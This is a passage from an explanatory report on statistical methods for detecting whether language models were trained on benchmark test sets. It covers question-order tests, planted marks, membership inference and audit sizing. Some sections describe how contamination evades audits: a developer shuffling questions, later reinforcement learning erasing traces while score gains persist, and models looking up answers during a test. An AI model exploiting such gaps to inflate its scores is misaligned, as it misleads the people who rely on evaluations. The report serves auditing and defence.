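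This explanation is plausible, but it would apply equally to a model that was confident because it could solve the problem. Besides being new, RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in having no word problems, awkward decimal answers, and a different reward. The results therefore don't rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation, although Wu and colleagues think they do. A fairer comparison would use new problems of the same kind as MATH-500, on which the untrained model was as accurate and confident as it was on MATH-500. The completion results don't depend on this comparison, and they are much stronger evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen the test.

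## Can a tester prove that a model was trained on the test?

A tester who accuses a developer of training on her test should be able to say how often her method accuses an innocent developer. She can calculate this for the exam with a random answer key, because a candidate who hasn't seen the key matches each letter with probability 1/4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the MATH-500 questions word for word. Few people would attribute that to chance, but the tester can't calculate the rate of false accusations here, because nobody knows how many questions the model would have completed if it had never seen MATH-500.

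*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this gap undermines most attempts at proof. To measure the false-alarm rate directly, the tester would have to train the same model again without her test. She doesn't have the developer's training data, and training a large model even once costs far too much.

A tester can limit the false-alarm rate by making a random choice before publishing the test. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. Later, someone ranks all billion possible numbers by the probability a model assigns to each. If the model was not trained on the article, its ranking is independent of the number the site drew, so that number has a 1% chance of being among the top ten million. In general, if the site draws from N possibilities and concludes that the model was trained on the article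 when its number ranks among the top k, the false-alarm rate is at most k/N. This holds for any model that was not trained on the article, whatever its other behaviour, because the randomness comes from the site's draw and not from the model.

The randomly chosen text must not reach the model through another source. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that a developer removed every passage of her books from the training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedias repeat the name. They therefore recommend using a meaningless string, hidden in a web page's code where only a program collecting text is likely to read it.

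A tester who made no random choice needs a symmetry instead, meaning a good reason to think that a clean model would treat the published version of her test the same way as some unpublished versions.

### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) identifies such a symmetry in the order of a test's questions. In many tests the order is arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the test should, on average, assign the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. A model trained on the test file has repeatedly been shown question 2 right after question 1, so it predicts question 2 better in that position. It therefore assigns a higher probability to the whole test in its published order than in other orders.

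The test works as follows:

1. The tester joins the questions into one long text in their published order and obtains its log probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text.
2. She shuffles the questions at random m times and obtains the log probability of each shuffled text.
3. She counts the shuffles that score higher than the published order. If there are c of them, the p-value is (c + 1)/(m + 1).

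For a clean model, the published order is equally likely to take any place when ranked with m random shuffles. With 99 shuffles, it comes first one time in a hundred. The p-value can't go below 1/(m + 1), so a p-value of one in a million would take almost a million shuffles, each of which requires running the model on the whole test.

Oren and colleagues therefore added a faster version. The tester cuts the file into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffles only within each block. For each block, she subtracts the average log probability of the shuffles from that of the published order. If the model is clean, these differences should average zero, and a t-test, a standard test of whether an average differs from zero, gives the p-value. This version can produce tiny p-values from about 50 shuffles per block, but its false-alarm rate is only approximately correct, so a p-value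 of 10⁻³⁸ means "extremely small" rather than an exact probability.

To try both versions, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, which made up about 0.1% of the training data.

| Copies of the test set in training | Number of test sets | p-value from whole-file shuffles | p-value from blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
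| 10 | 3 | 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 shuffles | About 10⁻³⁸ or lower |

In further runs with one to seven copies, detection was reliable only from around four. A single copy went undetected, so a high p-value doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the test.

Oren and colleagues also checked four public models on eight well-known benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The clearest exception, which they treat as borderline, was Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. Leaving out MMLU, which they analysed separately, they made 28 comparisons. By the union bound, the chance of at least one p-value that low could be as high as 2.8% even with no contamination.

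When the symmetry fails, the test can give false positives, as it did on MMLU. It flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files for models that can't have seen them: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM, which trained only on medical literature. If a file groups similar questions together, for example, even a model that never saw the file may well assign a higher probability to the published order. Oren and colleagues set those 14 files aside and treated the results from the other 43 as suggestive only. A tester can prevent this by shuffling her questions before she publishes them, which makes the order random and gives the whole-file version of the test an exact guarantee.

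A developer can defeat the order test by shuffling the questions before training. The test also needs log probabilities, which companies now rarely provide for their leading models.

### Marked questions with random answers

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, describe a method that needs only the model's answers. The name comes from the packs of dye that banks hide among banknotes to stain stolen money. The tester hides marked questions in her test:

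1. She chooses several phrases, such as "Find the hidden gem!", and adds each phrase to a different group of questions.
2. For each phrase, she draws one of the K answer options at random. She publishes that option as the answer to every question with the phrase, even where it is wrong.
3. When a new model appears, she asks it the marked questions and notes the option it chooses most often for each phrase.
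4. She counts the phrases for which this option is the one she drew.

A clean model may have strong habits, but they can't depend on the tester's draws. Its favourite option for each phrase therefore matches the draw with probability 1/K, independently of the other phrases, and the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. With ten options and eight phrases, the probability of exactly seven matches is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9, or 7.2 in ten million. Adding the probability of eight matches, 0.1⁸, gives 7.3 in ten million for seven or more. If she tests a thousand clean models against the same draws, the union bound keeps the chance of at least one false alarm below 0.1%.

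With only one phrase, the false-alarm rate would be 10%, however many questions carried it. Suppose a model answers "C" whenever it is unsure, and the tester has put the phrase on a hundred difficult questions. If she randomly drew "C" for that phrase, which has a one in ten chance, the model matches on all hundred. Those matches all depend on a single random draw, so they are much weaker evidence than they appear. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, two of the five clean models matched when MMLU-Pro carried a single phrase. With eight phrases, no clean model matched on more than one.

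They then trained the same five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on the marked test. After one pass through MMLU-Pro, four models matched all eight phrases and the fifth matched seven. The marks worked less well on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, where the tester randomly chose an opening sentence instead of an answer option. Llama 2 matched only four of eight phrases there, which a clean model would do about 0.5% of the time.

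Other training data can also weaken the marks. When Cheng and colleagues mixed the marked questions with about three and a half times as many questions from another benchmark, the models matched between five and eight phrases. A clean model would still have only about a 0.04% chance of five matches. But the mixture had only 1.6 million tokens, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test anything near the billions used in a model's main training, so it is unclear how well the marks would survive at that scale.

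The method can't help with tests that are already public. In these experiments a tenth of the questions carried marks, and those questions don't measure skill. A developer who notices the repeated phrases can also delete them, so a low number of matches is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on the test.

### Publishing one of several right answers

Ishida and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that doesn't require wrong answers. The tester writes questions with more than one right answer and publishes only one of them, drawn at random. For example, "Name a prime number between 20 and 30" has two right answers, 23 and 29. The tester flips a coin and publishes 29. A clean model may be able to produce both answers, but it has no information about the coin flip. If every question has two right answers, its expected score is therefore at most 50%, and a score well above that shows that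 the model has information about the coin flips.

The binomial distribution again gives the p-value. On 200 such questions, a clean model that never makes a mistake would match 120 or more with probability 0.3%. A clean model that makes mistakes would be even less likely to, so the tester doesn't need to know how skilled the model is.

However, a weak model can memorise many answers without exceeding the 50% ceiling. If a model knows 60% of the material, its expected score is 30%. If it also memorises the published answers to a fifth of the questions, its expected score rises to 44%, still below the ceiling. For a model that knows everything, any memorisation pushes the expected score over the ceiling, although it may take many questions to show this. The method therefore works best on the strongest models.

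The ceiling also makes the benchmark less precise. Two models that know 80% and 90% of the material would score 40% and 45%, so the gap between them halves while the chance errors grow. If those errors are independent, the tester needs nearly eight times as many questions to tell the models apart equally well. She could avoid this by privately marking the models against the full list of right answers, but then other people couldn't calculate the same scores.

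*Watermarking* is another way to build a random choice into a test. A secret key divides the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words, and the tester words her questions so that green words appear unusually often. A model that trains on enough of this text will use green words slightly more often too. Zhang and colleagues consider this method sound and report that it works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but a single benchmark is normally a far smaller share of a large model's training data.

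### Familiar text and the wrong comparison

Most existing tests contain no random choice that the tester can use. She can still look for signs that a model has seen a text, which is called *membership inference*. The simplest score is the average log probability that the model assigns to the words in the text. Min-K% uses only the words with the lowest probabilities, since a model that has seen a text should assign very low probabilities to fewer of its words. The zlib score compares the model's log probability with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, because repetitive text is easy to predict even if the model has not seen it.

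None of these scores has a natural threshold. Researchers usually set one by scoring text that the model can't have seen, often because it was written after training ended. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested this practice on eight collections of seen and unseen text. On all eight, simple classifiers that used only the text, without querying a model, did better than the best published membership method.

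The largest gap was on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia pages about events. Its "seen" pages date from before 2017 and its "unseen" ones from 2023 onwards. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the best membership method identified 43% of the seen pages. A check that looked only for dates in 2023 or later identified 52%, and a classifier that counted words identified 95%.

Matching the dates more carefully doesn't always solve the problem. One collection used only books published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg, the website that hosted them, had added the unseen books later, after changing its link format from ".htm" to ".html". A classifier using such details identified 55% of the seen books with a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 19% for the membership method.

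The membership methods' published success rates could have arisen without any memorisation, so they are poor evidence that the methods work, although Das and colleagues haven't shown that the methods relied on dates and links. In one collection, where the seen and unseen papers were only a month apart, the classifier and the membership method each identified less than 3% of the seen papers, again with a 1% false-alarm rate.

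A random split made before training removes these differences. The Pile, a public collection of training text, has an official test set held back in this way, so researchers can compare it fairly with the training portion. A method that passes this check has a known false-alarm rate for models trained on the Pile. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish its false-alarm rate on a commercial model with secret training data.

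Research on image generators shows how much the comparison group matters. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) tested whether a generator reproduces its training images. They set aside some images at random before training. After training, they counted the generated images that were near-copies of a training image and subtracted the number that were near-copies of a held-out image. They then shuffled the "training" and "held-out" labels many times, recalculating the difference each time. If the generator hasn't memorised anything, the labels are interchangeable, like the order of the questions.

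Among 24 generators that copied almost nothing, this test raised no false alarms. An older test, which checks whether generated images lie closer to the training images than held-out images do, flagged ten of them. The older test can flag a generator that hasn't copied if it produces mostly typical images, because these are close to all real images, including those it wasn't trained on. Majhi and Bagchi simulated such a generator with no access to the training set. The older test gave very strong evidence of copying, while shuffling the labels gave a p-value of 0.91, which is not evidence of copying.

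Tests of single images had a similar problem. When a generator receives the caption of a training image, its output tends to resemble that image more than it resembles random images, simply because the caption describes it. Comparing each image with random ones produced 596 false alarms among 2,365 images that the generator hadn't memorised. Majhi and Bagchi instead compared each image with others that the generator had produced from their captions but not memorised. This comparison identified 36 of 61 known memorised images and almost never flagged a control.

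A valid comparison can also raise an alarm when a model hasn't reproduced its training data. With the same shuffling of labels, a count of how many generated images had a training image as their nearest neighbour flagged seven of the 24 generators. These alarms weren't statistical errors, because the generators had fitted their training images too closely, but the generators hadn't reproduced those images.

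### Asking a model to recite the test

Some testers try to get a model to recite the test, as in the Qwen2.5 experiment. Zhang and colleagues accept this as evidence when the recited text is long and hard to guess. If the tester tries P prompts and U different continuations are about equally plausible, a model that wasn't trained on the test will produce the exact text with probability at most about P/U. U is enormous for several sentences of ordinary prose, but it may be quite small for one line of code that fixes a well-described bug.

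In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs, partly because models could recite its contents. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also gives flawed tasks as a reason. Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those. Some tasks rejected correct fixes for not using a function name that the task description never mentioned.

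These two problems make each other worse, because a model that has seen the original fix may know the missing name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled roughly which version of Django, a web framework, had introduced an option that the task required but didn't mention. Such a detail works like an accidental DyePack mark, but its false-alarm rate is unknown because the programmers didn't choose their names at random and a skilled model might guess some of them.

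To look for recall more systematically, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task and its official fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw the details out of another model, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information the other model revealed. OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given away too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

Those examples vary in strength. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and reproduced the bug description, the fix and the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Both would be very hard to do by guessing. GPT-5.2 also produced an exact fix, which made a login function stop early if the username or the password was missing. But its prompt included a hint about the missing username, so a good programmer could have written much of the fix without seeing it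 first.

OpenAI didn't report how often the same questioning would produce apparent recall from a model that had never seen the answers. The original fixes are also public in the software's history, so a model could have learned them there without seeing SWE-bench Verified. Where the model learned them makes little difference to someone who relies on the score, since it had learned the answer either way, but it matters more if a developer is accused of training on the benchmark itself.

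OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because recall was rarer there and no model recited a complete fix. These results don't rule out models looking up answers during the test, as the Cursor audit of SWE-bench Pro showed.

### Auditing a closed model one word at a time

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, tried to detect familiar text without log probabilities or recitation. Their method looks at whether extra context helps a model predict the next token:

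1. The tester gives the model the beginning of a document from her test and records the next token it predicts.
2. She repeats this with extracts from three similar documents in the same test placed in front.
3. She does this at up to 16 places in each of about 100 documents, which takes at most 3,200 requests.
4. Among the predictions that the extra text changed, she calculates the share that went from right to wrong.

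On an unfamiliar test, the extra documents usually improve the model's predictions because they indicate what kind of text will follow. On a test it has memorised, the model already predicts many tokens correctly, and the extra text is more likely to disrupt those predictions. If a high share of the changes are for the worse, this suggests that the model was trained on the test.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on 11 open models with known training data. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen dataset scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.95 for whole datasets but only 0.78 for single documents.

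Most of the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, the weakness that Das and colleagues identified. A classifier given only the text achieved an AUC of 0.72. Lau and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they trained 56 models and chose at random which of 16 datasets each one would train on.

| Score | AUC with mostly newer text as the comparison | AUC with randomly chosen training data |
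|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Min-K% | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| zlib | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The new method still worked well with random assignment, so differences between old and new text can't explain all of its success. zlib fell almost to chance, which suggests it had partly been detecting such differences. The two columns aren't fully comparable because the models in the second experiment trained directly on a few small datasets. This probably made those datasets easier to detect by log probability.

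In the first experiment, Lau and colleagues also set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At that threshold, the method detected 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. But six of the nine false alarms involved the same collection of 2025 patents, which the method flagged for six of the 11 models. A tester whose dataset resembled those patents could wrongly accuse more than half of the models she checked, even though the average false-alarm rate was about 5%.

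Lau and colleagues describe their audits of five commercial models as exploratory. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, text that they expected the models to have seen didn't score clearly higher than text from 2026. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 weren't reliable, because in about 93% of replies without the extra documents, the models responded as a chat assistant instead of continuing the text. Opus got the highest possible score on MATH-500, but only three of its predictions had changed, all in one document.

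## How many questions does it take to detect partial memorisation?

A model's training data may include only some of a test's questions. For example, someone may have discussed a few of them on a forum, or a developer may have removed most copies of the test from the data but missed some. The fewer questions the data includes, the more the tester has to check to find a pattern. If she finds nothing, the data may contain none of the questions, or her audit may have been too small. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) calculates how large an audit has to be.

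### A mixture of seen and unseen questions

Suppose the model saw a fraction α of the questions, called the *exposed fraction*. (This α is unrelated to the error rate in Wald's test.) The tester draws m questions at random and applies a *probe* to each. A probe is any measurement of the model's behaviour on one question, such as the probability it gives to the text. The probe's results have one distribution for unseen questions and another for seen ones, so the tester's results come from a mixture of the two, with weights 1 − α and α.

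Let r be the probability of a result on a seen question divided by its probability on an unseen one. Over unseen questions, r averages exactly 1, and its standard deviation is the *separability*, ρ (rho), which measures how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen questions. Suppose a probe flags 20% of unseen questions and 60% of seen ones. Then r is 3 for a flag and 0.5 for no flag, and ρ is 1. If the probe flagged only 40% of seen questions, ρ would be 0.5.

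If training on a question has no effect that the probe can detect, ρ is zero and no number of questions will reveal memorisation, even if the model was trained on the whole test. If a model reproduces a random nine-digit number from the test, ρ is very large and one question can be enough. Most probes fall between these extremes.

### The limit on any test

Shihab and colleagues prove a limit on the power of any test that uses a given probe. If a model saw a share α of the questions, a result on one randomly drawn question is 1 − α + αr times as likely as it is for a clean model. For a clean model, this ratio averages 1 and its square averages 1 + α²ρ². The ratios for m independent questions multiply to give L, which also averages 1. The square of L averages (1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ, so the standard deviation of L is √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1).

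A test raises the alarm for some sets of results and not for others. Its power minus its false-alarm rate is the average of L − 1 for a clean model, counting only the results that raise the alarm. The largest possible value comes from raising the alarm whenever L is above 1. Because L averages 1, its distances above and below 1 balance, so this value is half the average distance. An average distance can't exceed the standard deviation, which gives

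power ≤ false-alarm rate + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1).

If a model has seen a tenth of the questions in a 30-question contest, no test using a probe with ρ = 1 can have power above about 34.5% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The real figure is probably much lower, since a normal approximation for the best test gives about 14%. The probe that flags 20% of unseen questions would flag six of the 30 on average for a clean model and 7.2 for the exposed one, a difference smaller than the typical chance variation in the count, which is about 2.2.

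When the exposure is hard to detect, the second term in the limit is close to ½αρ√m, so the chance of detection depends on the product αρ√m. If the exposed fraction halves, the tester needs four times as many questions to have the same chance of detecting it. If it falls from a tenth to a hundredth, she needs a hundred times as many.

### How many questions are enough?

The limit shows which audits can't succeed, but the tester also needs to know how many questions are enough. Most detection methods give each question a score, and she compares the average score on her test questions with the average on questions the model hasn't seen. The *strength* of a score, e, is the difference between its averages on seen and unseen questions, divided by its standard deviation on unseen ones. Shihab and colleagues prove that e can't exceed ρ.

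For a false-alarm rate of 5%, she sets the threshold 1.645 standard errors above the average for a clean model. For 80% power, the average for the exposed model has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.486 in total after rounding. Partial exposure raises the average by αe√m standard errors, so she needs about

m = (2.486/(αe))²

questions. If the model saw a tenth of the test, that is about 620 questions when e = 1 and about 2,470 when e = 0.5. The table turns the formula round to give the smallest exposed fraction that she can detect with 80% power.

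| Strength of the score (e) | 30 questions | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None | None | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | None | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1 | 45% | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"None" means that even a model that saw every question would go undetected more than 20% of the time. The formula assumes the model saw only a small fraction of the questions, so the larger percentages are rough estimates.

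It also assumes that the tester knows exactly how a clean model would score. In practice she estimates that score from n₀ control questions the model hasn't seen, which reduces the effective number of questions from m to 1/(1/m + 1/n₀). With 250 controls, that number stays below 250 however long the test is, so even with e = 1 she couldn't reliably detect an exposed fraction below about 16%.

The questions also have to be independent, and questions from the same template are not. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* measured the effect on ordinary scores by giving a small mathematics model sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that assumed independence contained the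 true score only about half the time.

The tester's access to the model affects e. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) describes a detector that cuts short a model's written reasoning. The detector gave stable results with 50 to 100 questions when it had access to the model's token probabilities, but needed about 1,000 when it could only check whether the model's answers were consistent.

### Testing the formula

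Shihab and colleagues first checked whether a score's strength, measured in advance, predicts the power of an audit. They tested three models from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, each on news and on Wikipedia text. Across these six combinations of model and text type, the predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in power, as measured by R². The predictions were less accurate for audits with middling power, where the average error was between 6 and 25 percentage points.

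However, all six combinations failed a validity check. The seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier given only the texts could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.95. The results support the arithmetic, but the scores may have reflected differences in subject matter rather than what the models remembered.

For a fairer test, the researchers took Wikipedia and news passages and split each collection in half at random. They trained six small models on one half, with four copies of each passage, which gave twelve combinations of model and collection. Nine passed the validity checks. To detect an exposed fraction of 20% with 80% power, the formula gave between 14 and 72 questions, but the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. The formula gave too few questions in all nine cases, typically about 60% of the number needed.

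The strength of the scores mostly held up between the calibration data and the audit, so a loss of strength doesn't explain the failure. Shihab and colleagues suspect the normal approximation, which is least reliable with few questions, and a permutation test that raised fewer false alarms than allowed, but they did not separate these causes. The formula also ignores the extra variation that partial exposure creates, which may be part of the problem. If a fifth of the questions score three standard deviations higher than the rest, the average depends heavily on how many of those questions the tester happens to draw. Allowing for this alone lowers the predicted power from 80% to about 70%.

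Their solution is to simulate the audit instead of relying on the formula:

1. The tester applies the probe to calibration questions, some of which she knows the model saw.
2. She builds many mock audits from the results, each with the exposed fraction she wants to detect, and runs the real test on them.
3. She finds the smallest number of questions that gives 80% power, with a margin for error.
4. She checks that number on calibration questions she had set aside. If it falls short, she tries one and a half times as many, then twice as many.

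This planner recommended between 30 and 120 questions in eight of the nine cases, which gave power between 78.5% and 92%. Its recommendations were typically about a third higher than necessary. In the ninth case it gave no number. This was correct, because an audit with the 22 questions recommended by the formula detected the exposure only 1% of the time.

These budgets are small because the models had just trained on several copies of each passage, which made e between 1.7 and 3.5. In earlier trials with SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, e was only about 0.5 to 0.6 in the combinations that passed the checks. With e this low, the formula gave no workable budget for an exposed fraction of 20% with 250 controls. The researchers haven't tested the planner on large modern models or on models that return only text.

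### The form of the leak

A tester who plans for word-for-word copies may need far more questions than expected if the model saw the test in another form. Shihab and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on SQuAD questions in four forms, five times each, and compared every run with a matching run on clean text. The question counts below come from the formula, with an exposed fraction of 10% and the measured difference as e.

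| What the model saw | Difference from the clean run | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 600 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.70 | 1,300 |
| Question with its words shuffled | 0.44 | 3,200 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | No number is enough |

The answer-only models seemed to show a weak signal, but the clean runs showed it too, so it came from the extra training in general. The comparison is somewhat unfair to paraphrases, because only 138 of the 200 questions had an acceptable one. But the order was the same in all five runs, and it suggests that an audit can easily miss a leaked answer key.

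### Estimating how much the model saw

An alarm shows that the model probably saw something, but not how much, so Shihab and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the exposed fraction, α. The bound uses the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the audited questions (A), for questions the model hasn't seen (U) and for questions it has seen (S). Without chance errors, α would be (A − U)/(S − U). To allow for chance errors, the tester subtracts a margin from the numerator and adds a margin to the denominator. For 95% confidence, the margin for each average is √(ln(120)/(2n)), where n is the number of questions behind that average.

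This bound is valid but rarely useful. With 512 audited questions and 250 unseen controls, the two margins on the top line add up to 0.166. In the first six combinations, the average scores of seen and unseen questions differed by at most 0.26, so an exposed fraction of 20% would raise A above U by at most about 0.05. The bound was zero in every audit. To get a positive bound for exposed fractions of 10% to 20%, a tester would need between 3,500 and 79,000 questions in each group. A positive bound would be good evidence of exposure, but testers can infer almost nothing from a bound of zero at ordinary test sizes.

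### How often do audits get the right answer?

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three published detection methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the 335 audits where they knew whether the model had trained on the data, the methods were correct 201 times (60%).

LLM Dataset Inference compares a model's scores on suspect text with its scores on similar text it hasn't seen. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses comparison text written by another model. CoDeC, like Lau and colleagues' method, tests whether extra examples from the same dataset make the model's predictions worse. The last column of the table gives the score, calculated from the detailed results, of a program that always answers "not trained".

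| Method | Correct | Always answering "not trained" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 28 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 96 of 144 |

The constant answer would have been right about 220 times, more often than the three methods together. This comparison is slightly unfair to CoDeC because it counts "uncertain" results as wrong. The constant answer would also have detected none of the real cases, whereas LLM Dataset Inference detected about half. That method raised false alarms in about 15% of the other cases, above the intended rate of 10%.

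Some of the errors came from unsuitable comparisons. LLM Dataset Inference got 28 of 32 audits right when the seen and unseen text came from the same collection. But it wrongly reported that all three sizes of the OLMo 2 model had trained on the practice questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the practice questions differ from the test questions used for comparison, for example in style or difficulty. More questions wouldn't help, because they would only strengthen the evidence that the two sets differ.

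Other errors came from a shortage of data. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 12 of 32 audits right when its writing model was trained on only 2,000 documents, and 23 of 32 when that model was trained on nearly the whole collection. Most benchmarks don't contain that much text. Shihab and colleagues plan to check whether their method could have predicted failures like these, but they haven't yet.

### Later training can hide the traces

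A model can also lose the traces of a leak while keeping much of the benefit. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025; not the BenchJack team) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, together with worked solutions from a stronger model. They then trained it briefly with reinforcement learning on other questions and measured how well ten detection methods could separate the seen half from the unseen half.

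The AUC of a method based on the average log probability of the model's responses fell from 0.75 before the reinforcement learning to 0.61 afterwards. The AUC of the best method, which also uses a reference model, fell from 0.89 to 0.80. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these AUCs can be converted into values of e, and the formula then gives the number of questions needed to detect an exposed fraction of 10%. That number rises from about 650 to about 3,800 for the log-probability method, and from about 200 to about 430 for the best method. With longer reinforcement learning, several methods came close to guessing, and the number of questions needed grows without limit as a method approaches that level.

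The contaminated model kept much of its advantage. On average, it scored 8.8 points higher than a clean model before the reinforcement learning, and 5 points higher afterwards than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning. Further ordinary training on clean data didn't hide the traces, so the model hadn't simply forgotten the questions.

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to *clipping*, a limit on each update. Wu and colleagues also used clipping to explain how random rewards could help a model recall answers. When Wang and colleagues removed clipping, the AUC of the log-probability method fell by 2 points instead of 14. They argue that clipping lets the model's confidence rise more on unseen questions than on seen ones, until its confidence is similar on both.

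Hiding a leak may not require reinforcement learning. The researchers also took four models that could already reason well and trained them on benchmark questions and solutions as a last step. Average scores rose by between 3 and 12 points, but almost every detection method did little better than guessing. The models had become more confident on similar unseen questions too. They may have learned something general from the solutions, in which case part of the gain was real skill. Either way, a tester who measured e on a model before its final training could badly overestimate the power of her audit.

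### Error bars on very small tests

Many of the hardest tests now have between 15 and 50 questions, too few for most audits and for the usual error bars. The usual 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, has two weaknesses on a short test. It assumes that chance errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, but a score of 93% can fall much further than it can rise. It also has zero width when every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

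*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* shows both problems on the 15-question AIME 2025 II maths contest, where some models' error bars had no width and others extended past 100%. The *Wilson interval* avoids both. It contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy.

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson interval |
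|---|---|---|
| 14 of 15 correct | 81% to 106% | 70% to 99% |
| 15 of 15 correct | 100% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 correct | 82% to 98% | 79% to 96% |
| 0 of 30 questions recited | 0% to 0% | 0% to 11% |

If a model recites none of 30 randomly chosen questions in an audit, it might still be able to recite about a tenth of the wider collection, as the last row shows.

In simulations with 100 questions and a wide range of true accuracies, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This error is modest but grows on shorter tests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wilson interval contained the true accuracy 89% of the time in its worst case, with 11 questions and a true accuracy of 95%. A more cautious tester can use the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which is based on exact binomial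 probabilities and is usually somewhat wider than necessary.

The *bootstrap*, a popular method that resamples the observed answers, doesn't solve the problem. If all 15 answers are correct, every resample will be all correct. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items, and the software released with the paper gives no statistics for fewer than 15.

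### What should a report of "no evidence" include?

A negative result should reassure the tester more when the audit has more power. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a model saw a tenth of the test and a 50% chance that it saw none of it. She runs an audit with a 5% false-alarm rate and finds nothing. If the audit had 30 questions and 14% power, the chance that the model saw those questions falls only from 50% to 48%. If it had about 620 questions and 80% power, the chance falls to 17%.

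A report of "no evidence" should therefore include:

- the number of independent questions, and the number of unseen controls
- the strength of the score, and the model and data that the tester used to measure it
- the smallest exposed fraction that the audit would have detected with 80% power, preferably from a simulation of the actual test
- the false-alarm rate on data that the model is known not to have seen
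- whether a classifier that reads only the text can separate the seen and unseen controls
- the form of leak that the controls represent, such as exact copies or paraphrases, and any training that followed

The report should also state what the audit was trying to establish. Kaur makes a similar point about safety tests, where the same test can be too small to compare two models but large enough to set a useful upper limit on one model's rate of misbehaviour. With 400 prompts, a tester has only a 19% chance of detecting that one model misbehaves half as often as another whose rate is 1%. But if a model never misbehaves on 400 independent prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 0.75%.

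An outside auditor usually can't provide all of this for a closed model. She rarely has questions she knows the model saw, so she can't measure the strength of her score or calculate the power of her audit. She can report that she found nothing, but not how much exposure she would have missed. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable evidence that a model didn't train on a test.

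## What can a perfect record on random tests not rule out?

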